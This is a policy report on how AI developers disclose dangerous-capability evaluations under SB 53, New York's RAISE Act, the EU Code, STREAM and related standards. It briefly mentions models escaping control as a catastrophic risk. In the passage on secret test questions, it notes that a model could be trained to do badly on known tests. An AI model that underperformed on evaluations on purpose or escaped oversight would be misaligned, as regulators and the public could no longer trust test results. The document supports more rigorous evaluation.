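SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must report on risk. Because the threshold measures computing rather than ability, a very capable model trained efficiently could fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions.

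The law also covers a narrower range of risks than the EU Code and leaves out manipulation of the public. A "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

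SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new model to publish "summaries" of its risk assessments and their results, including how far third-party evaluators were involved. Suppose a developer wrote: "We tested whether the model could give expert-level help with biological weapons. It stayed below the threshold in our framework. One outside organisation took part in the testing." These three sentences appear to meet the requirement for that risk without giving a score or any information about elicitation, uncertainty or human baselines. Under the law, disclosure that matches industry best practice is "encouraged, but not required".

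The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a company knew that its testers had barely tried to draw out the model's abilities, the invented statement above might well be misleading. But a prosecutor would first have to find out how the testing was done, which the public summary would not show.

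The other provision makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework, so the developer sets part of the standard that the state enforces. If a developer promises in its framework to test a helpful-only version of its model and report the number of attempts, the state can penalise it for not doing so. A vague framework contains fewer commitments that the developer could violate, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove detail.

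SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but sensibly requires them to describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full text for five years. These requirements apply only to information redacted from a document. If a developer writes a summary without describing the elicitation, it has redacted nothing and doesn't have to tell readers that anything is missing.

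Large developers must also assess the risks of using their own models internally and send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than this fine for a company with billions in revenue.

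### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment made the law more like California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law now uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which developers count as large.

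New York's amended law requires developers to "clearly publish a transparency report" before or when they release a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This duty sets the time and place of publication but doesn't require developers to explain their elicitation, uncertainty or baselines. Because the amended law closely follows California's SB 53, a summary that satisfies California will probably satisfy New York too.

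Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included third-party audits, but the final act omits them, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. An auditor could have compared a company's short public summary with its test records, which neither New York nor California now requires anyone to do. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

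A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The office will also be able to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a later version of the Wiley alert. If this authority extends to the contents of transparency reports, New York could require developers to describe elicitation without passing another law. Hochul's office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer that repeatedly published poor reports would risk larger fines than in California, but far smaller ones than the EU's maximum.

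### The unpublished federal framework

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government test the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Conner explained in Lawfare that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon afterwards gave developers reason to doubt how voluntary the framework would be.

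The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would begin using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer could take part without reporting elicitation, uncertainty or baselines.

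There are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, or to refuse those requests and few others. A list of tasks that the government considers dangerous could guide an attacker, and some tasks may draw on classified intelligence. Officials can also change an unpublished test as soon as models become too capable for it. Companies that take part voluntarily may be more candid about a model's weaknesses if they don't expect them to be made public.

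These arguments mostly support keeping the questions and individual results secret. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the rules on which models the framework covers, how long testing lasts, what access testers get, and what kind of finding would lead officials to object. The EU has published rules of this kind in the Code while keeping full Model Reports private. Preventing gaming is a poor reason to keep the rules from the public if the participating companies have already seen them, because those companies have the most to gain from gaming the test.

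Besides leaving developers unsure what evidence to prepare, secrecy about the rules prevents outside scientists from pointing out badly designed tests. It also prevents anyone from checking that officials treat two companies alike, which matters when the government is in open conflict with one of them. The administration could meet most of these objections by publishing the framework with the sensitive parts removed and explaining each removal, as SB 53 requires of companies.

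### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Companies also made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

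The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, so until the standards exist, each auditor and its client will have to agree on what to examine. An audit of internal controls also need not involve evaluation results. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without checking whether the procedure would have revealed a dangerous ability. The standards will be much more useful to readers of evaluations if they require auditors to check how developers elicit a model's abilities and to say publicly what they checked.

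Three major proposals were before Congress on 4 December, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

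The MONITOR Act would probably change reporting to the government the most. Under SB 53, a developer can release its model even if its summary lacks detail. A regulator that has to approve the release could refuse until it gets the missing details. Evaluators inside a company might not need a written report, because they could watch the tests. The public would not necessarily learn more from either arrangement unless the final law also required publication.

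### One report for California, New York and the EU

A developer covered by SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code could end up writing three accounts of the same risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney's report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single reporting standard to serve all three. The standard covers the risks of internal use, which matter because companies run their most capable models in-house for weeks before the public can use them. Evaluations published at launch come too late to inform decisions made during those weeks.

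The California and EU requirements on this subject are fairly compatible. In California, developers normally submit a summary every three months, while the EU Code requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. A quarterly report with the EU's level of detail could serve as both. California officials would receive more than the law requires, and the exemption from public records law would keep the report confidential. METR (2025) similarly offers a free example of a safety framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53 and provides for reports on internal use.

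A single report would suit regulators better than the public. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers make different decisions and need different information. They think benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. That is true of a bare score, but a policymaker deciding whether to restrict a model needs someone on staff who can interpret the full result. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want standard topics and formats so that readers can compare companies. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations.

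These aims are compatible if a developer keeps one detailed record of each evaluation and writes shorter versions from it. Developers could extend the same approach from internal use to the evaluations they publish at launch. Signatories to the EU Code already have to document their elicitation and scoring for the AI Office, so adding the less sensitive parts to a public system card would take little extra work. California and New York could require this by replacing the word "summaries" in their laws with a short list of what a summary must contain.

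## What must a reviewer know about a test's design?

The STREAM standard lists in detail what such a summary could contain. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, after taking advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation. STREAM covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but many of its criteria would also suit a cybersecurity test.

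### How STREAM scores a report

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A model report earns 1 point for meeting the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error, such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. A report with only the margin of error gets half a point, while a report with only the number of runs gets 0 because full-credit details don't count towards the minimum.

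Some of the 28 criteria apply only to certain test designs, so few tests have to meet them all. Three apply only when people mark the answers, and three only when an autograder does. Another three apply only when there is a human baseline, and two only when there isn't. A short-answer test with an autograder and a human baseline therefore has 23 criteria to meet.

McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders too little to scrutinise unless it fully satisfies every criterion, but they offer half points to recognise good-faith efforts. The total can hide a serious gap, because a report could get 11.5 out of 23 by giving partial information about everything, or by giving full information about the scores and none about the safeguards.

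Everything has to appear in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper contains a human baseline and the developer doesn't repeat it, the developer gets no credit for it. But a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body and includes that body's attestation.

STREAM's scores cover only the reporting, partly because reporting is easier to judge consistently. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a report gives the number of runs, but they may well disagree about how much a troubleshooting test reveals about weapons. Before finishing the standard, the team had five people score two recent model reports with it, then clarified the wording in response to their feedback.

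### Threat relevance

A developer must state which capability a test measures and which threat it relates to, including who might misuse the model and how. Otherwise, a reader could take a result about one danger as reassurance about another. For example, a model that can't design a new virus may still help a novice grow a known one.

The developer should also explain which scores would justify concluding that the model has a capability or lacks it. McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering these questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so further testing is needed.

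A reviewer must know how hard a test is, because a low score on an easy test helps rule a capability out, while a high score on a hard test helps rule it in. Without that information, a reader could mistake 65% on an easy test for proof of danger, or 10% on a very hard one for proof of safety.

For full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it chose these score ranges before or after testing. A developer that already knows its model scored 58% has an incentive to set the threshold at 60%.

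The last requirement in this group is a sample question with an answer, which the developer can redact, and a note on whether the question is typical of the test. Readers tend to judge a whole test by the one question they see. If that question is unusually hard, they will overestimate a model that scores well.

### Test construction and grading

The report must give the number of questions, the format of the answers, and who wrote the answer key. If the developer used only part of a longer test, the report must also explain how the developer chose that part. If a developer kept only the 40 hardest questions out of 200, the model would get a low score, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model is weak. An overly strict answer key has the same effect, for example if it gives a volume as 500 microlitres and the grader rejects "0.5 millilitres".

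When people mark the answers, readers need to know their qualifications, how many there were, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. They also need to know how far the graders agreed, and a simple percentage can make agreement look better than it was. Suppose two experts each accept 80% of the answers and give the same verdict on 80% of them. Two graders who accepted 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that STREAM accepts, corrects for this:

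kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 when markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A reader who saw only "80% agreement" would trust the marking too much, because that figure includes agreement by chance. Low agreement might come from vague questions, unclear instructions, or a subject on which experts disagree.

How graders settle their disagreements also affects the score. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, graders disagreed on 23% of questions, discussed them, and excluded the 7% of responses they still couldn't agree on. Excluding such responses makes the remaining marks more reliable but may remove the most difficult material.

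For an autograder, the developer must identify the model it uses, describe its instructions, and report whether anyone compared its marks with those of experts. In STREAM's example, three experts re-marked 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. Rank correlation measures only how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers. An autograder that gave every answer two marks fewer than the experts did would have a rank correlation of 1 with them and still make the tested model look weaker than it is. To judge whether a model is below a threshold, a reader also needs the average difference between the two sets of marks, which STREAM doesn't specifically require developers to report.

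### Elicitation

The report must state which versions of the model the testers used and whether the released version was among them. If they tested only an earlier version, the report must also estimate how that version's abilities differ from the released model's to earn full credit.

The report must also list the safeguards active during each test. A model can score low because it lacks the relevant knowledge, because it refuses to answer, or because a separate filter blocks its answers. If someone later finds a way past the refusals or the filter, the low score is reassuring only if the model lacked the knowledge. Even that reassurance may not last if the developer used "unlearning", which is training that removes knowledge from a model, because attackers can sometimes recover what was removed.

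For full credit, the developer has to describe how hard the testers tried to get past the safeguards, or explain why they didn't try. "We tested with safeguards on" could otherwise mean anything from no attempt to six weeks of attacks.

Testing a version without safeguards helps, but its score isn't always the upper limit of what the model can do. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may also damage its performance. Reporting results for both versions is therefore more useful than reporting either alone.

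The third requirement is a description of the elicitation, including the prompts, tools, scaffold and any extra training. Full credit also requires stating the limits on time and computing. The number of attempts allowed can greatly change the score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each question on any one attempt. It would score about 30% with one attempt per question, but about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if the testers allow five independent attempts and count the best. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who can tell which answer is right, for instance by running a piece of code, but it exaggerates the danger from someone who can't.

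### Model performance

STREAM leaves the choice of summary statistic to the developer, but says the mean and the maximum will probably be the most informative in most cases. In its fictional example, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. Readers need both figures because the maximum shows that the model can sometimes give expert-level answers, and the average shows that it doesn't do so reliably.

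Readers need the number of runs to interpret either figure properly. If a model produces a dangerously good laboratory protocol in 2% of runs, a tester who stops after ten runs has about an 82% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁰). The maximum also tends to rise as testers add runs, so the best result from three runs isn't comparable with the best from thirty.

The developer must also report results under different conditions, such as with more tools or fewer safeguards, or say that it didn't test any. The fictional model's average rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and to 63.7% when the testers also raise its computing limits and take the best of five answers. This increase of about 16 points suggests that a determined user could get much better results from the model, but someone who saw only the 47.3% might assume it had reached its limit.

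### Baseline performance

When a developer compares its model with people, it must report how many took part, their qualifications, how long they had and what tools they could use. For full credit, it must also report how it recruited and motivated them. Without these details, a reader may believe that the model beat experts when it beat unmotivated people working outside their field.

Expertise can be narrow. In STREAM's example, the experts average 62%, but microbiologists score 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both topics would be below these microbiologists on modification and above them on delivery.

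A flawed expert baseline can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. If the experts had too little time or were poorly paid, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous. If each expert answered only questions in their own speciality, the baseline will be higher than any one person could reach on the whole test, and a dangerous model could look safe.

A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer some other comparison. Many compare the new model with an older one, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can have a "ratcheting" effect. If each release scores 4 points higher than the last, the developer can truthfully call each increase small, even though the score rises 20 points over five releases.

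### Interpretation

In the final group, the developer must state its overall conclusion about the model, explain how much each test contributed, and describe the evidence that would have shown the conclusion to be wrong. One of STREAM's examples lists five conditions and raises the model's risk level if at least three hold. They include beating the experts' average on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. Such a list lets a reader see whether a model met none of the conditions or was only one short of the three needed to raise its risk level.

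Registering these conditions before testing makes it harder to change them afterwards. But a developer gets full credit for disclosing whether it did so, even if the answer is "no", so readers need to look at the answer as well as the score.

A reader could also wrongly assume that a test result will stay true. Users often find better ways to get results from a model after its release, so STREAM requires a forecast for the next three to six months. For models that anyone can download, the forecast must cover one or two years, because the developer can't easily withdraw them.

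The report must also state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. If the last results arrived the day before launch, the team would have had little time to act on them, yet readers would naturally assume that the tests informed the decision. McCaslin and colleagues cite news reports that some teams have had only days or even hours. In their example of good practice, the team has two weeks to discuss the results, and the release follows ten days later.

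The last criterion is internal disagreement. A rating of "medium risk" looks unanimous unless the developer says otherwise. In STREAM's example, three of the eight people on a safety team object to the rating, and a panel of three outside experts supports it two to one. The company keeps the rating but agrees to retest the model sooner. A regulator who knew this would probably look more closely at the objections. But outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim that nobody disagreed, so both that claim and silence on the matter are weak evidence of agreement.

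### One result, with and without the details

Suppose a developer writes, "Model X scored 40% on our virology troubleshooting test, below the experts' 52%, so it does not reach our threshold for biological weapons." A reader would reasonably conclude that the model falls well short of expert ability. The table adds invented details of the kind STREAM requires.

| Group | What the developer adds | How the reading changes |
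|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The concern is novices growing a known virus. Before testing, the developer decided that a score below 30% would rule the ability out and one above 52% would require more safeguards. | A score of 40% is in between and settles nothing. |
| Construction and grading | There were 120 short-answer questions. An autograder and two virologists gave the same verdict on 57 of 60 sampled answers, with errors in both directions. | Marking errors probably don't explain the low score. |
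| Elicitation | Testers used the released version, which refused 24 questions in every run. They didn't try to get past the refusals. | The model might know the answers to some or all of the 24. |
| Model performance | The score is the average of five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 49%. The best run scored 46%. | The result is fairly stable, but the interval doesn't account for refusals. |
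| Baseline performance | Ten virologists had two minutes per question and no internet access. | Experts with more time would probably have scored above 52%. |
| Interpretation | The safety team had two days to consider the results. Two of its seven members thought the refusals made the score unusable. | The developer knew about the main weakness before release. |

On average, Model X answered 48 of the 120 questions correctly, which gives the reported 40%. It refused 24 questions and got half of the other 96 right. If it had done equally well on the refused questions, it would have scored 50%, and if it had got them all right, 60%. The experts' 52% falls within this range, so the developer's conclusion doesn't follow from the test.

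Some of the added details favour the developer. The marking looks sound, and a fairer baseline would probably put the experts further ahead. But the refusals, which the original sentence left out, are a large enough problem that a reviewer should ask for a rerun on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

This entry could earn full marks under STREAM if it added a sample question and a few other details. Readers would then know why the test was inconclusive, although the result itself would not change.

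### Who did the testing

STREAM contains much less about the testers than about the test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that reports also cover the testers' expertise and background, their access to the model, their time and budget, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. Developers could add this information to an existing model report instead of publishing a separate document.

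Two outside groups might both report that they "found no dangerous capability", even though one had three days with the public version of the model and the other had six weeks with a version that had no safeguards. The second group's finding is much stronger evidence because that group had more time and access. A reviewer must also know who paid for the test, since a company that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

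Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025, rating each topic from 0 to 2. Thirteen reports scored 0 on access and resources, and 17 scored 0 on integrity, which covers how the testers were selected and paid. As with STREAM, these scores measure only disclosure. A report that stated there had been no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that topic.

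Audit Cards also include "obsolescence criteria", which are changes that would make a result out of date, such as substantial further training. These would help a buyer or regulator who reads a report months after the tests, when the developer may have updated the model.

### Registering a plan before the test

A developer could run ten tests, publish only the six with reassuring results, and still satisfy both STREAM and Audit Cards. Pre-registration makes this harder because the tester files a dated plan before collecting any data, and readers can later compare the plan with the report. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice because researchers had too much freedom to report whatever looked best.

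*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, builds pre-registration into a procedure with six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the tester files the plan in a time-stamped repository, either publicly or privately. The final report must explain any departures from the plan. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier proposals, including STREAM, recommended pre-registration but gave few details on how to do it.

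Testers can still change their plans. If they discover that the answer key is wrong for 20 questions, they should remove those questions. Because the original plan is on file, readers can see the change and ask whether the testers made it before or after they saw the score.

Pre-registration is harder for AI developers than for a medical researcher running a single trial, because developers test a model repeatedly while training it. By the time they write a plan for the final tests, they may already have a good idea of the results. Carro and colleagues suggest deciding at the start which tests will track progress and which will judge the finished model. They also think public registration discourages testers from secretly running a test before registering it, since feedback might force them to change the plan. A private registration offers much less protection unless someone independent can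 check it against the report.

Two of the protocol's ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, but the protocol is voluntary and not part of the EU Code.

### Guidance from governments

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has written on NIST's website that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, let alone of whether the measurement was valid. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

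Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough and the final version should treat reliability as a separate aim of evaluation. Two models can both average 50%, one by always solving the same half of the tasks and the other by solving each task half the time. A customer who needs dependable results on the tasks the first model solves might prefer that model, but an attacker who can keep trying would get much more from the second. To tell the models apart, a reader needs results for each task over several runs, which STREAM doesn't require.

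Canada's industry department has published a shorter list, which is meant for every kind of evaluation and evaluator. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out five minimum disclosures:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- the method
- the model or system tested and its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

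ISED is more direct about uncertainty than the EU Code, and proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival model that scored 87 might not be better. The explicit requirement to disclose conflicts of interest is also useful, particularly for outside testers. But the list doesn't mention human baselines, internal disagreement or the time allowed for interpretation, so a report on Model X could follow it and still omit several of the details in the table.

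ISED and STREAM also differ on how uniform reports should be. ISED recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's risk and potential impact. It considers report templates useful, including one from CAISI, but warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. McCaslin and colleagues also worry about superficial compliance, and respond by making their questions more specific. For example, they ask about the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key rather than how the developer made the test. Specific questions seem better for basic facts such as the number of runs and the active safeguards, which every benchmark report can give in a sentence. Flexibility makes more sense for new kinds of test, where nobody yet knows which details will matter most.

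STREAM and NAAIMES (2026) differ more over interpretation. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated evaluations in July that leave the interpretation of results out of scope. That may suit an institute that passes its results to someone else to interpret, but it would be inadequate for a developer's model report, for which STREAM's interpretation criteria are among the most important.

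NAAIMES also excludes red-teaming and tests of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. It refers readers to other documents on agent tests, including NIST's draft and a METR protocol.

### Human uplift studies

A report on a human uplift study must include details that a benchmark report can leave out. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn that meeting STREAM's criteria is not enough for these studies, and they add some provisional advice from interviews with people who have run them.

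Participants in the comparison group, who are meant to work without AI, may use it anyway. Suppose 30% of novices can complete a laboratory task with a model's help and 10% can do so without it, a true difference of 20 percentage points. If half of the comparison group secretly uses a similar model at home, that group's success rate rises to 20%, and the study finds a difference of only 10 points. AI summaries in search engines could have a similar effect without anyone breaking the rules. A reviewer who doesn't know how the researchers monitored participants could easily mistake a badly controlled study for evidence that the model is harmless.

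Poor use of the model can also hide its effect. For example, some participants don't realise they can send it photographs of their experiments. Researchers should therefore report what training they gave participants, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how much experience participants had with AI. Employees of an AI company are convenient to recruit, but they may be much better at using models than the novices the study is supposed to represent.

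More specialised guidance began to appear in 2026. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running randomised controlled trials. The solutions it describes include shared libraries of standard tasks, which could make studies easier to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from four kinds of validity long used in social science: whether the statistics are sound, whether the model caused the observed difference, whether the task measures the intended ability, and whether the result applies elsewhere. It adds a fifth principle, transparency and repeatability, because readers need the details of a study to judge the other four.

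The US government is working on its own version. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a first public draft, SP 2400-801. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The comment period runs until 22 February 2027, so developers publishing uplift studies this winter will have only a draft to follow.

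## How much do developers disclose today?

Developers almost always publish a test's score, but they often leave out details that STREAM asks for and readers need to interpret the score. Two audits have measured how often this happens. In 2025, three researchers scored the chemistry and biology tests in three model reports by hand. In June 2026, a much larger team used software to check about 102,000 published results. Some test descriptions in the autumn 2026 reports are far better than any the 2025 audit found, but the level of detail still varies a lot between tests.

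### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough about those tests to score. Some competitors had released no report on their main model, so these three probably disclosed more than the average developer.

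All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which came out after the last of the reports. The developers couldn't have used it as a checklist, so the scores reflect what they included without it.

For most of the tests, two analysts separately noted the evidence in the report for each criterion and scored it. All three researchers then met to discuss disagreements and settled the few that remained by majority vote. They also sent their judgements to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores. This should have caught most details that an analyst had overlooked in a long document. The Gemini report received slightly less checking because the team ran short of time and only one analyst did the first reading.

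Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly in one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. These totals take the best example of each criterion from any test in any report, so they describe the best of all the reports combined. Results for individual tests were much lower.

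| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and a weapons knowledge test (its joint best) | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| Best example from any report | All tests | 16 of 23 | 70% |

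All three developers used a version of SecureBio's virology test but reported it differently. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, so readers couldn't tell whether its score was high. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals, so readers couldn't tell how precise their scores were.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The researchers note that the virology comparison favours Gemini, because the experts had to find every correct answer and Gemini only had to choose one.

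The seven criteria that no report met include giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for example, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. It described the subject but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall textbook facts or plan a difficult procedure. A high score would be far more worrying if the test required planning.

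Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. They looked only at benchmarks for chemical and biological risk, so their results may not hold for cyber tests or human uplift studies. They had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the 2026 reports, which would show whether that has continued.

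### The Evaluation Cards audit

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. The results came from 30 organisations through a shared repository, public leaderboards and direct contributions. The database covers benchmarks of all kinds, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Its four main figures are easy to misread because each has a different denominator and software collected most of the data.

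The team counted each combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring metric as one entry. Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the team required only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. Omitting the maximum length can matter because a low limit can cut a model off before it reaches its answer. For agent tasks, the team also required an evaluation plan and a statement of limits, and no agent-task entry had either.

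For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, developers' entries in the database contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for outsiders' entries. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers report their settings less well. That may be true, but the figures cover only what reached the database, and an exact zero could also come from the way it collects results. Outside testers often use standard software that records settings automatically, and the database has converters for three such tools. If a developer gives the temperature only in a footnote in a long system card, the database's software may miss it.

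**Documentation of benchmarks (10.7%).** The team checked 28 fields for each benchmark, such as its purpose, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of them, or 10.7%. Most of this information comes from cards that another project generates automatically, and the median is so low mainly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Among the benchmarks used on OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark without a card may still be well documented in a paper that the software didn't read.

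For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in the database, only one party had reported a result, so a reader who doubts a score usually can't compare it with another party's. That one party is often someone other than the developer, so the 98.2% isn't the share of results that are unchecked developer claims. Outsiders reported 87% of the 213 results for GPT-5, for example. Results from developers alone were most common for agent tasks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

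The team found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported a score on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, about 900 in total, only 7.2% had such a gap. Presumably many of those pairs had no metric in common, in which case 7.2% understates the disagreement. But the 181 groups are a small and unrepresentative sample, so the 51.9% figure doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

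Some of the gaps could be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two runs of the test will differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time. Other gaps may come from mismatched names. The team checked a sample of 200 benchmark names, and the software had matched only 77.4% of them correctly. In one case, two organisations gave Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the same benchmark. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

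Settings and second reports are too scarce in the database for matching errors to be the only cause. But the database is a poor guide to how much any particular developer has disclosed, because a detail absent from it may have been reported but missed by the software, and checking this requires reading the reports.

### Two virology results from September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on SecureBio's virology test for models they released in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. The test is one of the few dangerous capability evaluations both companies still use, and they reported different details about it.

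| Detail | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals as successes | 58% |
| Number of questions | 322 | Not given in this card |
| Version tested | One that refuses some questions | Unclear |
| Human baseline | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts | Average of an unstated number of experts |
| Score that the developer treats as notable | 31% | 22.1% |

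Anthropic says it described the test in detail in earlier system cards. This saves space, but readers have to find the right card and can't be sure the test is still the same. Anthropic had updated its testing software so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old software, but Opus scored 0.55 and Mythos 0.59 on the new software. Their order reversed, so a reader who compared a score from an older card with one from this card could rank them wrongly.

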